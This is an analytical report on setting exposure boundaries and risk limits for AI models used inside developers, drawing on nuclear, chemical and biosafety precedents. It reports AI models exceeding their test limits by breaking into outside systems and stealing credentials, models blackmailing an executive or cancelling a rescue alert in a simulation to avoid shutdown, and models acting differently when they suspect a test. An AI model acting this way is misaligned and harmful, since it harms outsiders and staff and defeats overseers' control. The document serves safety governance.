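| Security firm (Anthropic's model) | None | 27 July or later | Credentials taken and used to enter further systems |
| Company found by scanning (Anthropic's model) | None | 27 July or later | Break-in to an online application |
| Services Australia (OpenAI's agent) | None | 10 September, for a breach on 19 June | Non-public statistics and internal files read, and a test file created |
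| Unnamed organisation (Meta's model) | Outside organisation | Unclear | Access to its systems |
| DseWiki (OpenAI's agents) | None | Unclear, but its moderators had noticed by June | Over 15,000 edits, which volunteers had to clean up |

None of these eight parties belongs to the developer's on-site staff, and as far as anyone has reported, none took part in the test that affected it.

The table covers a small share of the known cases. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November, and Inc. Russia reports that the complaint cites at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public. The complaint also alleges that some incidents exposed employees' personal data, apparently at the organisations the agents had entered.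 If so, the receptionist at risk may work for a company that has never dealt with the developer. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

The count of zero doesn't show that staff were safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic were searching for models that had got out, and their reviews could easily have missed harm that stayed inside. Anthropic's earlier record of Mythos Preview includes harm of this kind, such as the model shutting down colleagues' evaluations.

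The recorded harm to outsiders is mainly lost time and lost confidentiality. According to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, which summarises the California complaint, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences of a two-and-a-half-day attack. Nobody has reported a physical injury in any of these cases.

### When staff are the target

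The best-known evidence that a model might harm the people it works with comes from a simulation. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model handled a company's email and found messages showing that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

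In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. Each model could cancel the automatic alert that would have brought help, and most did.

In the blackmail scenario, the model needed only an email account, so it could have threatened the executive just as easily while he was at home, or targeted someone at a supplier or a client instead. In the server room scenario, the danger depended on his being in the building. On-site staff can therefore be exposed to both kinds of harm, while outsiders normally face only the kind that travels over a network.

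These percentages don't estimate how often a model would blackmail a real colleague. The researchers deliberately left the model few good options and put the compromising details where it was bound to read them, and they knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This result makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as play-acting and a low score on such a test less reassuring.

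Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this evaluation. That is progress on this scenario, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test, particularly a famous one. The break-ins of 2026 involved even later models.

A human insider can also use an internal model to target staff. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room for executives. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters report, describes court documents alleging that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI had given its staff that tool.

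### Three ways to draw the boundary

A developer could draw the exposure boundary around its site, around everyone who has agreed to be exposed, or around whatever the model could affect if one safeguard failed. Whichever it chooses, the developer must treat the people and organisations inside the boundary as exposed, and everyone else is supposed to be out of the model's reach.

Four kinds of company are hard to place: cloud hosts, which rent out the computers that models run on; evaluation contractors, which build and run tests; embedded evaluators, who study a developer's models from inside the company; and software suppliers. In the table, "inside" means the party is on the developer's list.

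| Party | By site | By contract | By reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Outside, unless the site includes rented data centres | Inside only if its contract covers this risk | Inside if one failure would open its systems to the model |
| Evaluation contractor | Outside if it works from its own premises | Inside | Inside |
| Embedded evaluator | Inside at the office, outside at home | Inside if she has agreed personally | Inside wherever she works |
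| Software supplier | Outside | Usually outside | Inside if one failure would let the model alter its product or contact its staff |

### The site

A site boundary suits harm that a model causes through a building's systems. If the model can lock the doors or set off the fire-suppression system, the people in danger are those inside, whatever their jobs and whoever employs them. The developer can also enforce this boundary with badges and a visitor list.

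A boundary drawn around the developer's site works badly for cloud hosts, because a model on rented computers may run in a building someone else owns. Excluding that building leaves the model's physical location outside the boundary, but including it means the developer has to count the host's technicians, and perhaps unrelated customers' equipment nearby, as part of its site.

Anthropic kept its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure, cut off from its own sensitive systems, which protected the company and its customers' data. But isolation from the internet failed in the environment run by its contractor, Irregular. A boundary around Anthropic's offices would have excluded both that environment and everyone the models reached through it.

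Embedded evaluators could cross a site boundary every day while doing the same work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give outside evaluators access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. Researchers from one of the four firms, Goodfire, will work at OpenAI. If one of them logged in from home with the same access, she would be off the site, but the model could do the same damage to her files as it could at the office.

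Software suppliers are rarely on the site where their products are used. OpenAI's models found several flaws in one supplier's software, and OpenAI reported them so the supplier could fix them. The supplier's other customers, whom no site plan would have identified, also had an interest in those repairs.

### The contract

A contract records who has consented to the risk. Relying on contracts works best for an evaluation contractor, which chose to test dangerous models, has expertise in them, and can charge for the risk or turn down the work.

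Even so, Irregular may not have agreed to the risk it faced, because agreeing to host a sealed test doesn't mean agreeing to host one with internet access. Anthropic attributes the access to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about it. Nor could the two companies have consented by contract on behalf of a security firm that neither had thought about.

Whether an embedded evaluator has accepted the risk depends on who signed the agreement. An evaluation firm can accept a risk for its business, but the employee it sends may have learned of the assignment only a week before it started. She may also lack information about other models in the building, since Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

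Commercial ties complicate the firm's own consent. Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties. The usual objection is that they could soften an evaluator's findings, but they could also make it harder for the firm to refuse a dangerous assignment.

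A cloud host could sign a contract that names the risk, but its other customers wouldn't be party to it, and they are often the ones harmed. OpenAI's models entered individual accounts on four services, and the company has seen no evidence of wider damage to the services. In Anthropic's third case, Claude broke into an application in a cloud account that had no connection to the test.

Suppliers range from large vendors with negotiated licences to volunteers who maintain open-source code in their spare time. A licence lets the developer use the software, but it doesn't mean the supplier has agreed to be a target. The volunteer usually has no agreement with the developer. Suppose a model needed a change to an open-source package and sent its maintainer dozens of insistent messages, then threatened to embarrass him publicly. The permission he gave everyone to copy his code would not cover those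 messages.

People who put a system online don't agree to the risk of attack just because they have been publicly warned about it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised online services to consider that AI agents might find and exploit their weaknesses quickly and at scale. Kwon likewise suggested to the Australian inquiry that organisations spend more on protecting their websites. This is good advice, because criminals will use such agents as well, but the teacher with the chemistry wiki gets nothing in return for the extra work.

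Under this method, nearly all the affected parties in 2026 count as outsiders whom the models should never have reached, which seems right. Its practical weakness is that a developer can use contracts to identify the people who have agreed, but not to determine which of the others are in danger.

### Reachability

A reachability boundary encloses everything the model could affect if any one safeguard failed. American design rules for nuclear power plants use a similar test, requiring that safety systems still work after any single component fails.

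To draw the boundary, the developer first lists its safeguards, numbered 1 to *n*. Let *R*₀ be the set of people and systems that the model can affect while every safeguard works, and let *R*ᵢ be the set it could affect if safeguard *i* alone failed. The boundary *B* encloses all of these sets:

*B* = *R*₀ ∪ *R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

Suppose a developer with 500 staff tests a model behind three safeguards. While they all work, the model can affect only the files of the ten researchers who run the test. The failure of each safeguard would add a different group:

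- If the password store failed, the model could read the personnel records of all 500 staff.
- If the employee who approves outgoing email made a mistake, it could write to the company's 2,000 outside contacts.
- If the network filter failed, it could connect to any system on the internet.

Because of the filter, the boundary includes practically everyone online. If the developer added a second filter that would hold even if the first one failed, neither filter's failure would expose anyone on its own, and the boundary would shrink to the 500 staff and the 2,000 contacts. The method's main attraction is that engineers can reduce the number of people exposed in this way, whereas shrinking a site boundary requires moving a wall.

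The method assumes that safeguards fail one at a time, but two safeguards that rely on the same belief can both fail if that belief is wrong. The break-ins in Anthropic's three incidents occurred in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, but they weren't independent, because everyone involved believed that the machines had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that several measures by it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time.

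A developer also has to decide whether the model's own restraint counts as a safeguard. Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different model, and the models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the open internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three isolated cases.

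OpenAI found a much larger difference between settings. According to Tom's Guide, its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT setup. Developers often remove that setup's protections for internal tests, so they shouldn't count on them when they draw the boundary for internal use. It would be safer to assume that the model's own restraint might fail too, and to work out whom the model could reach if it did.

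Indirect harm is harder to trace. Claude never selected the security firm as a target, and nobody listing the parties involved in the test would have included it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which was the firm's scanner. Anthropic counts three organisations that its models broke into, but the owners of the other 14 systems had also run the malicious code. A boundary that stopped at the first system the model touched would have included the package registry but none of the owners of those 15 systems.

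For software suppliers, the developer would have to count everyone who installs their products as at risk, and the suppliers may not know who that is. The developer also can't inspect the barriers between a cloud host's customers, so it has to rely on the host's assurance that those barriers would hold.

An employee who can approve a payment or open a firewall is also a route out of the test environment, and the chance that she can be pressured into helping depends on what information the model has about her. In Anthropic's simulation, information about an affair was enough to create such a route. Nobody can list every weakness of this kind, and a developer that tried would have to collect the kind of personal information that a model could use.

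The boundary also goes out of date, because every new tool, account or permission can change what the model could reach. The model may find a route before its developer does. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July attack, described the agent as mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things. The developer needs to map what the model can reach before the model does, and to update that map whenever the model gains access to something new.

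Reachability is the best guide to whom a developer must count, because methods based on the site or the contract leave out most of the people whom models reached in 2026. A contract can still help the developer decide which of the people it counts may bear more risk, if they knew what they were agreeing to. The site also matters wherever the model can operate doors, lifts or machinery.

An embedded evaluator, for example, would be on the list because the model could reach her files. She might accept a looser limit for the model she had agreed to study, but not for another model that controlled the lifts. The teacher with the chemistry wiki hasn't agreed to anything, so she should have the same protection as the public. The developer can provide it without knowing her name, because a working second barrier would protect her along with everyone else on the internet.

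## Setting risk limits for each group

Once a developer has listed the people its model could affect, it has to decide how much risk each of them may bear. It needs more than one kind of limit, because a limit that keeps a cleaner safe may still allow a pandemic, and the cleaner may still be in serious danger if the developer only limits pandemic risk.

### Three measures of risk

Individual risk is about one person. Suppose a site could have *n* kinds of accident. Accident *k* happens *f*ₖ times a year on average, and *q*ₖ is the chance that it kills her, allowing for the hours when she isn't there. As long as the numbers are small, her yearly risk of death is

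*f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*q*ₙ

Expected casualties are about a group. If accident *k* kills or seriously injures *C*ₖ of its members on average, the group's expected casualties per year are

*f*₁*C*₁ + *f*₂*C*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*C*ₙ

Societal risk is about the size of a single event. For any number of deaths *N*, it is the combined yearly frequency of all the accidents that would kill at least that many people:

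*F*(*N*) = the sum of *f*ₖ over every accident *k* with at least *N* deaths

Engineers plot *F*(*N*) against *N* and require the curve to stay below a chosen line.

The three measures can rank the same hazards differently. Suppose accidents at a factory kill one of its 200 workers each year, while a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a leak that kills 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a nearby town. Both hazards have one expected death a year. Individual risk is much higher at the factory, at 1 in 200 a year for each worker compared with 1 in 100,000 for each resident of the town. But no single accident at the factory kills 50 people, whereas the leak would kill 1,000 at once.

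### The British limits

Hazardous industries in many countries use limits on individual risk that match those of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), according to the consultancy Risktec. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives them as yearly chances of death:

| | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

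Between the two figures, a risk is "tolerable" only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The two groups have the same lower limit and differ only in the upper one.

The upper limit rests on equity, the idea that everyone has a right to some level of protection whatever the benefits to others. So a company can't defend an extremely dangerous job by pointing to the good it does for everyone else. Below that limit, the operator can weigh costs against benefits.

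Risktec explains that HSE first used 1 in 1,000 as the worker limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. The figure didn't come from a theory of what workers ought to accept. By 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. An AI developer's office is a service workplace, so a researcher exposed to the full worker limit would face almost 400 times the average service worker's risk of death that year. Even the public limit would make her job more dangerous than farming. HSE said these limits "rarely bite" and described them as guidelines.

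The public limit also applies only to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A regulator could reasonably doubt that using a model to write code for next year's product serves that interest.

For societal risk, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from studies of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to the surrounding population just tolerable after improvements. HSE said the figure applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush. An AI developer that used it would be applying it even further outside its original scope.

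British nuclear regulation seems to distinguish less sharply between workers and the public for accident risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The regulator's accident targets appear to be the same for people on the site. If so, the 1 in 10,000 limit is ten times as strict as HSE's general limit for workers.

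Both could hold at once because the limit of 1 in 1,000 covers every way a job might kill someone, including falls and vehicle crashes, while an accident target covers only radiation accidents. A nuclear worker could face a risk of 1 in 10,000 from radiation accidents and several times as much from the rest of her work without exceeding either figure. Equal accident targets would also fit the pattern at American fuel factories, where the gap between the groups is much smaller for accidents than for routine exposure.

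This precedent matters for AI because internal models mostly pose a risk of accidents. A developer that cites British practice to justify a looser limit for staff would have to explain why it used the general workplace figure instead of the one for accidents.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Few AI developers could apply such limits directly, because nobody can estimate the risks well enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the limits to set capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and works out how capable an AI model would have to be for the risk to exceed the acceptable level. That level of capability becomes the threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it for day-to-day decisions.

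A hypothetical case shows what the choice of group does to the result. A developer worries that a model will break into its building's fire-suppression system. It expects 20 attempts a year and estimates that each success would kill any given person inside with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, each person's yearly risk is

20 × *p* × 0.001 = 0.02*p*

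The worker limit of 1 in 1,000 allows the model a success rate of up to 5%, while the public limit allows up to 0.5%. The developer can test the model against a copy of the system and add safeguards when the model's success rate reaches the relevant threshold. If one cleaner in the building counts as a member of the public, the threshold for using the model there drops from 5% to 0.5%, unless the developer can keep her out while the model runs.

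Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Thresholds make a company decide in advance what it would refuse to do, when it has less reason to rationalise. But they also reward whoever produces the lowest risk estimate, and someone still has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

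They don't propose separate limits for staff and outsiders, but they mention a precedent for grouping people by vulnerability rather than by job. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A developer with a nursery for its employees' children would have a vulnerable group inside its own building. The children have no assigned duties, can't consent and would be slow to evacuate.

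### An expected-harm model and its value for internal use

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put numbers on the harm from cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They estimate how much harm AI adds, total this over all types of attack, and multiply it by an exposure factor for how the developer makes the model available:

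added harm = exposure factor × total of (attempts × chance of success × harm per success)

The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, starts from an assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts. If 60% of those succeed at a cost of $4 million each, the added cost is $12 billion a year. With the other types of attack included, the total is $67.9 billion if the model is on sale through a public interface.

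| How the developer makes the model available | Exposure factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The model does have a value for internal use, which is practically zero. Anterola and colleagues conclude that only internal use clearly keeps a model this capable within their proposed range of acceptable harm.

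That conclusion depends on an unmeasured exposure factor. The paper describes the exposure factors as its own uncited assumptions, to be replaced by audited figures. Its benchmark is $1 billion of harm a year, a figure from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year. An exposure factor of 0.015 would reach that benchmark, so internal use passes only if the estimate of "about 0" is accurate to within one or two hundredths.

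The factor also covers only misuse by insiders, break-ins and theft of the model. It reflects how hard it is for an attacker to get access, which makes sense if the attacker is a person. Keeping customers away from a model doesn't help when the model itself is the attacker, so a realistic factor for internal use would need a separate term for attacks that nobody ordered. The paper is dated 20 July 2026, one day before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

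The model also can't show whether a particular person's risk is over a limit. It measures cyber harm in dollars for the whole world, so a receptionist's stolen savings and a bank's losses go into the same total. For biological weapons, it uses casualties instead, but it treats the civilian population as the target throughout and gives no figures for the number of attempts or deaths. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate harm at all for automated AI research, the risk most closely tied to internal use. They propose a trigger that applies when an AI model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This trigger doesn't require counting victims, and it can't be used to decide how to treat different groups of them.

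### The comparison with public models

Delaney and colleagues suggest a test that avoids absolute numbers. A developer should show that using an internal model doesn't create meaningfully greater marginal risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already do. Marginal risk is the risk an activity adds to what would exist without it, so the developer doesn't have to show that the model poses no risk. If a disgruntled employee could get the same help with a cyberattack from a publicly available model, the internal one adds little risk.

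The test is practical because comparing two models is easier than estimating how many deaths one will cause. But it works worst for the models that most need a limit. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for six weeks before announcing it, later completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Anterola and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, didn't complete the attack in any attempt. A developer with a model like Mythos Preview can't argue that it adds no risk beyond that of released models, at least for cyberattacks.

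Delaney and colleagues recognise that the gap may widen, since companies may try to avoid helping competitors by holding back models that speed up AI research. Their reporting scheme is also designed for systems riskier than anything the developer has released. For such systems, the comparison shows that there is extra risk, but deciding how much extra is too much requires an absolute limit.

Limiting each increase in risk doesn't cap the total risk. Suppose every new internal model is 10% riskier than the best public one, and the developer doesn't consider that increase meaningful. It releases the model, which becomes the new baseline, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level. A competitor's release would change the baseline in the same way.

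This test benefits people on the site more than outsiders, if the developer applies it to each group separately. Public models already expose everyone to some risk of cyberattacks, so part of the outsiders' risk from an internal model is not marginal. No public model controls the lifts in the receptionist's building, so her baseline is close to zero and nearly all the danger from an internal model that does control them is marginal. An average over the whole population would hide her extra risk, because it would include billions of people who never use those lifts.

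### Three invented accidents

Forty people work in an automated laboratory where an internal model runs the equipment. A serious accident happens 0.01 times a year on average, or once a century, and kills each person with a probability of 0.03. Each person's yearly risk is

0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

This is less than a third of the British worker limit and three times the public limit. If all forty are involved staff who have accepted a worker's risk, the laboratory can operate, as long as the developer has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. If six of them are cleaners who count as members of the public, the laboratory has to cut their risk by at least two-thirds. It could do this by keeping the cleaners out for two-thirds of the time, if accidents are equally likely at any hour. If the developer adopted a single accident limit of 1 in 10,000 for everyone on the site,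 the laboratory would exceed it for all forty, however they were classified.

Classification can also change how much a developer must spend on precautions when the risk is below both limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, covered chemical sites that could have major accidents ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. In the laboratory, a precaution that halved the risk would prevent 0.006 deaths a year, worth £9,900. The guidance expected operators to pay more than the value of the benefit, by a factor that rises towards a suggested maximum of ten as the risk approaches the limit. The developer might therefore have to spend up to £99,000 a year. A person who faces a risk of 9 in 100,000 is almost at the limit for the public but far below the limit for workers, so a precaution that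 would be optional if she counts as a worker could be compulsory if she counts as a member of the public.

The second accident is a global catastrophe. It has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year and would kill a million outsiders and all 5,000 of the developer's staff.

| | Laboratory accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of staff exposed | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
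| Individual risk of an outsider | 0 | At most 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.012 | 1.005 |
| Yearly chance of 50 or more deaths | 0 | 1 in a million |

The catastrophe has over 80 times as many expected deaths as the laboratory accident, but each person's risk is 300 times lower. That risk is well below both individual limits and at the boundary of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. Leaving out the staff reduces expected deaths only from 1.005 to 1, so how they are classified makes almost no difference.

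Only a limit on large events would constrain it, and the 50-death figure isn't enough by itself, because 1 in a million is far rarer than 1 in 5,000. The limit has to become stricter as the number of deaths rises. HSE's guidance extended the 50-death figure with a line on which events that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. For *N* deaths, the limit is then

(1/5,000) × (50/*N*) = 0.01/*N*

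For a million deaths this gives 1 in 100 million a year. The catastrophe is a hundred times too likely.

That answer depends on the slope of the line. If events that kill ten times as many people had to be a hundred times as rare, the limit for a million deaths would be about 1 in 2 trillion. In its guidance, HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra weight in this way because recent research had questioned it. HSE also said that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. So at those chemical sites, the regulator didn't enforce the kind of limit that matters most for a catastrophe.

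In the third accident, the model seriously injures 60 staff and nobody else. A rule for events with more than 50 casualties covers this accident if it counts staff, as SB 53 does (though SB 53 also has conditions about the cause). If the rule counts only outsiders, the accident has no casualties under the rule. If the rule leaves out only involved staff, it applies as long as no more than nine of the 60 are involved. A developer could then avoid the rule by giving ten of them some work with the model before the accident.

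It would be better to count everyone in the societal limit and distinguish between groups only in the individual limits. Leaving staff out of the societal limit barely changes the harm counted in a global catastrophe, but in an accident confined to the site it lets the developer ignore dozens of injuries. A researcher's consent may justify a higher risk for her, but it doesn't reduce the harm if an accident kills everyone in her building.

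A societal limit shouldn't replace the individual ones, though. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr's observation that autocratic governments and armies rely too heavily on societal risk, while democracies also consider what happens to each person. On the individual view, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Even if all forty people in the laboratory died, their deaths wouldn't reach a 50-death limit, so of the two limits, only the individual one protects them.

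### When the estimates are worse than the gap between limits

The worker limit and the public limit differ by a factor of ten. Many estimates of AI risk are uncertain by more than that, so a developer often can't tell which limits it is meeting.

The result for the laboratory depends on the assumption of one accident a century. If the true rate is one every 30 years, each person's risk is 1 in 1,000, which is the worker limit. If it is one every 400 years, everyone's risk is within the public limit. A laboratory run by a new model has no accident record that could show which rate is correct.

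Capability tests have a similar problem because they often involve few trials. Anterola and colleagues note that a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A model that fails all ten attempts to break into the fire-suppression system might still succeed a quarter of the time, well above the 5% that the worker limit allows. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the developer needs about 60 failures in a row. Showing that it is below 0.5%, as the public limit requires, takes ten times as many, or about 600.

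More trials wouldn't remove all the doubt, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Results also depend on the computing power the tester provides. In the simulated network attack, models did better as they were given more, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that gives a model more computing power in daily use than in the test may therefore underestimate its success rate.

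Estimates for catastrophes are even weaker. The cyber calculation starts from $500 billion of yearly harm from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers can at least check cybercrime estimates against records. But Anterola and colleagues point out that none of the three quantities in the formula has ever been observed for a sophisticated biological attack. Experts can refine their guesses but have no data to correct them with. In practice, no one could distinguish a yearly probability of 1 in a million, like the one in the invented catastrophe, from 1 in 10,000.

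Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking" if companies choose how to quantify their own risks. A probability means little until someone specifies the event it refers to, so a company could make a risk look smaller by its choice of event. For example, a developer could truthfully report that a model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a serious accident on each task. If the model does 1,000 tasks a day, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 3 in 10.

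Khlaaf and Myers West object more broadly to AI companies deciding what risk is tolerable. They think democratic institutions should decide this, and they note Starr's view that a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Britain set its nuclear limits in roughly that way. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended guidelines that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on, and HSE then published the limits. No comparable process has decided how much risk an AI developer may impose on people such as its receptionist.

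Separate limits are still useful when risk estimates are uncertain, but the burden of proof should fall on the developer. A developer that wants to use the looser worker limit could have to show that even a pessimistic estimate falls below it. For the laboratory, a pessimistic estimate of one accident every 20 years gives a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, which is too high even for involved staff. The developer would then have to improve the safeguards or gather better evidence before the researchers' consent made any difference. This follows HSE's approach. HSE said that a lack of evidence of risk shouldn't count as evidence of safety, and that under uncertainty it might focus more on the consequences of an accident than on its likelihood.

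Developers can also compare two people's risks much more reliably than they can estimate either one. If the cleaners spend a third as long in the laboratory as the researchers, and accidents are equally likely at any hour, the cleaners' risk is a third as high, whether accidents happen every 20 years or every 400. Even without knowing the accident rate, the developer can remove nearly all of the cleaners' risk by having them come in only when the equipment is switched off and the model can't turn it on.

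## Access zones inside the developer

Keeping cleaners out of a laboratory until the equipment is off creates a simple access zone. At an AI developer, many zones have no walls. A researcher can enter one from her kitchen table if her laptop connects to the right computers, while the person who vacuums around those computers may have no permissions at all. A line on a floor plan isn't enough, so for each zone the developer has to specify:

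- who may enter, by name or by role;
- which version of the model runs there, and with what tools;
- what the zone connects to, such as the internet, the payroll or the lifts;
- who may approve exceptions.

A gap in one of these can defeat the others. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes a court filing which alleges that the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room also used the company's internal AI tool to find out which officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If the allegation is true, the rule on who could use the tool worked as intended, and the weakness was in what the tool could search.

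Former employees had complained for years about a similar problem with OpenAI's code. The company kept most of it in one large repository, where staff with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. This describes at least two access zones. But a model that works through an employee's account normally has the employee's permissions, so it can also open any folder that the employee can open but doesn't need.

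### CERN's graded areas

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, classifies its premises by the radiation dose a person could receive in a year of work there. Its lowest limit is 1 millisievert (mSv), or 0.1 rem, the same as the American limit for members of the public.

| Area | Yearly limit | Highest hourly dose where people work all day | Highest hourly dose where people spend little time |
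|---|---|---|---|
| Non-designated | 1 mSv | 0.0005 mSv | 0.0025 mSv |
| Supervised | 6 mSv | 0.003 mSv | 0.015 mSv |
| Controlled (lowest grade) | 20 mSv | 0.01 mSv | 0.05 mSv |

The hourly figures follow from the yearly ones. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at 0.0005 mSv an hour receives 1 mSv. "Little time" means up to a fifth of working hours, or 400 hours, so the hourly dose can be five times as high.

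Controlled areas have further grades for places with up to 2 mSv an hour and up to 100 mSv an hour, and CERN prohibits normal access above that. The worker's yearly limit is 20 mSv in every grade. She would reach it in ten hours at 2 mSv an hour and in 12 minutes at 100, so people in the higher grades carry a second dosimeter that shows their dose as they work. CERN also divides its radiation workers into those who may receive up to 6 mSv a year and those who may receive up to 20, so a badge for an area doesn't by itself allow someone to receive the full dose permitted there.

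An AI developer could adopt the ideas that controls should tighten by degrees and that a limit should apply to a person whichever room they are in. Calculating exposure from time spent on site is harder to adopt, because it suits hazards such as lifts and laboratory equipment, which can hurt a cleaner only while she is there. If she spends 400 hours a year in the building, she is away from those hazards for more than 95% of the year. But if her payroll record is on the same network as the model, the model can reach it during all 8,760 hours of the year.

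Developers also have no way to measure this kind of risk as a dosimeter measures radiation, which is how CERN can tell a worker how much of her yearly limit she has used. A developer can log everything a model does, but can't tell from the log how close the model came to hurting someone.

### Approving people one at a time

Under 42 CFR Part 73 and similar agricultural rules, American laboratories that hold "select agents" (dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus) must register with the government, which must also approve each person who has access. The FBI first checks each person against a list of disqualifying facts, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, and, except for permanent residents, citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. Approval lasts at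 most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before they start and keep assessing it afterwards.

Under the rules, a person has access if she possesses the agent or *could gain* possession of it, so someone who can open the freezer has access even if she never opens it. This resembles the reachability boundary, but it covers people who could get to the hazard rather than those it could reach. In an AI company, anyone whose account could copy the model weights would have access to them, whatever her job.

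People without approval may clean or repair things in the laboratory, but an approved person must escort them the whole time if they could gain access to an agent.

All of this protects the pathogen from theft and misuse. A clean FBI check makes it less likely that a technician will steal anthrax, but it doesn't protect her from infection. The regulations address her health in a biosafety plan, which the laboratory must have in addition to its security plan. AI developers would do well to copy that separation, because a single "access policy" can easily end up covering only security.

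### Proposals for AI

Stix and colleagues found that limits on internal access and use recur in the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They therefore propose "internal usage policies" for advanced AI systems. A policy would determine who may use a system and under what conditions, with tiers based on need and possibly security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review.

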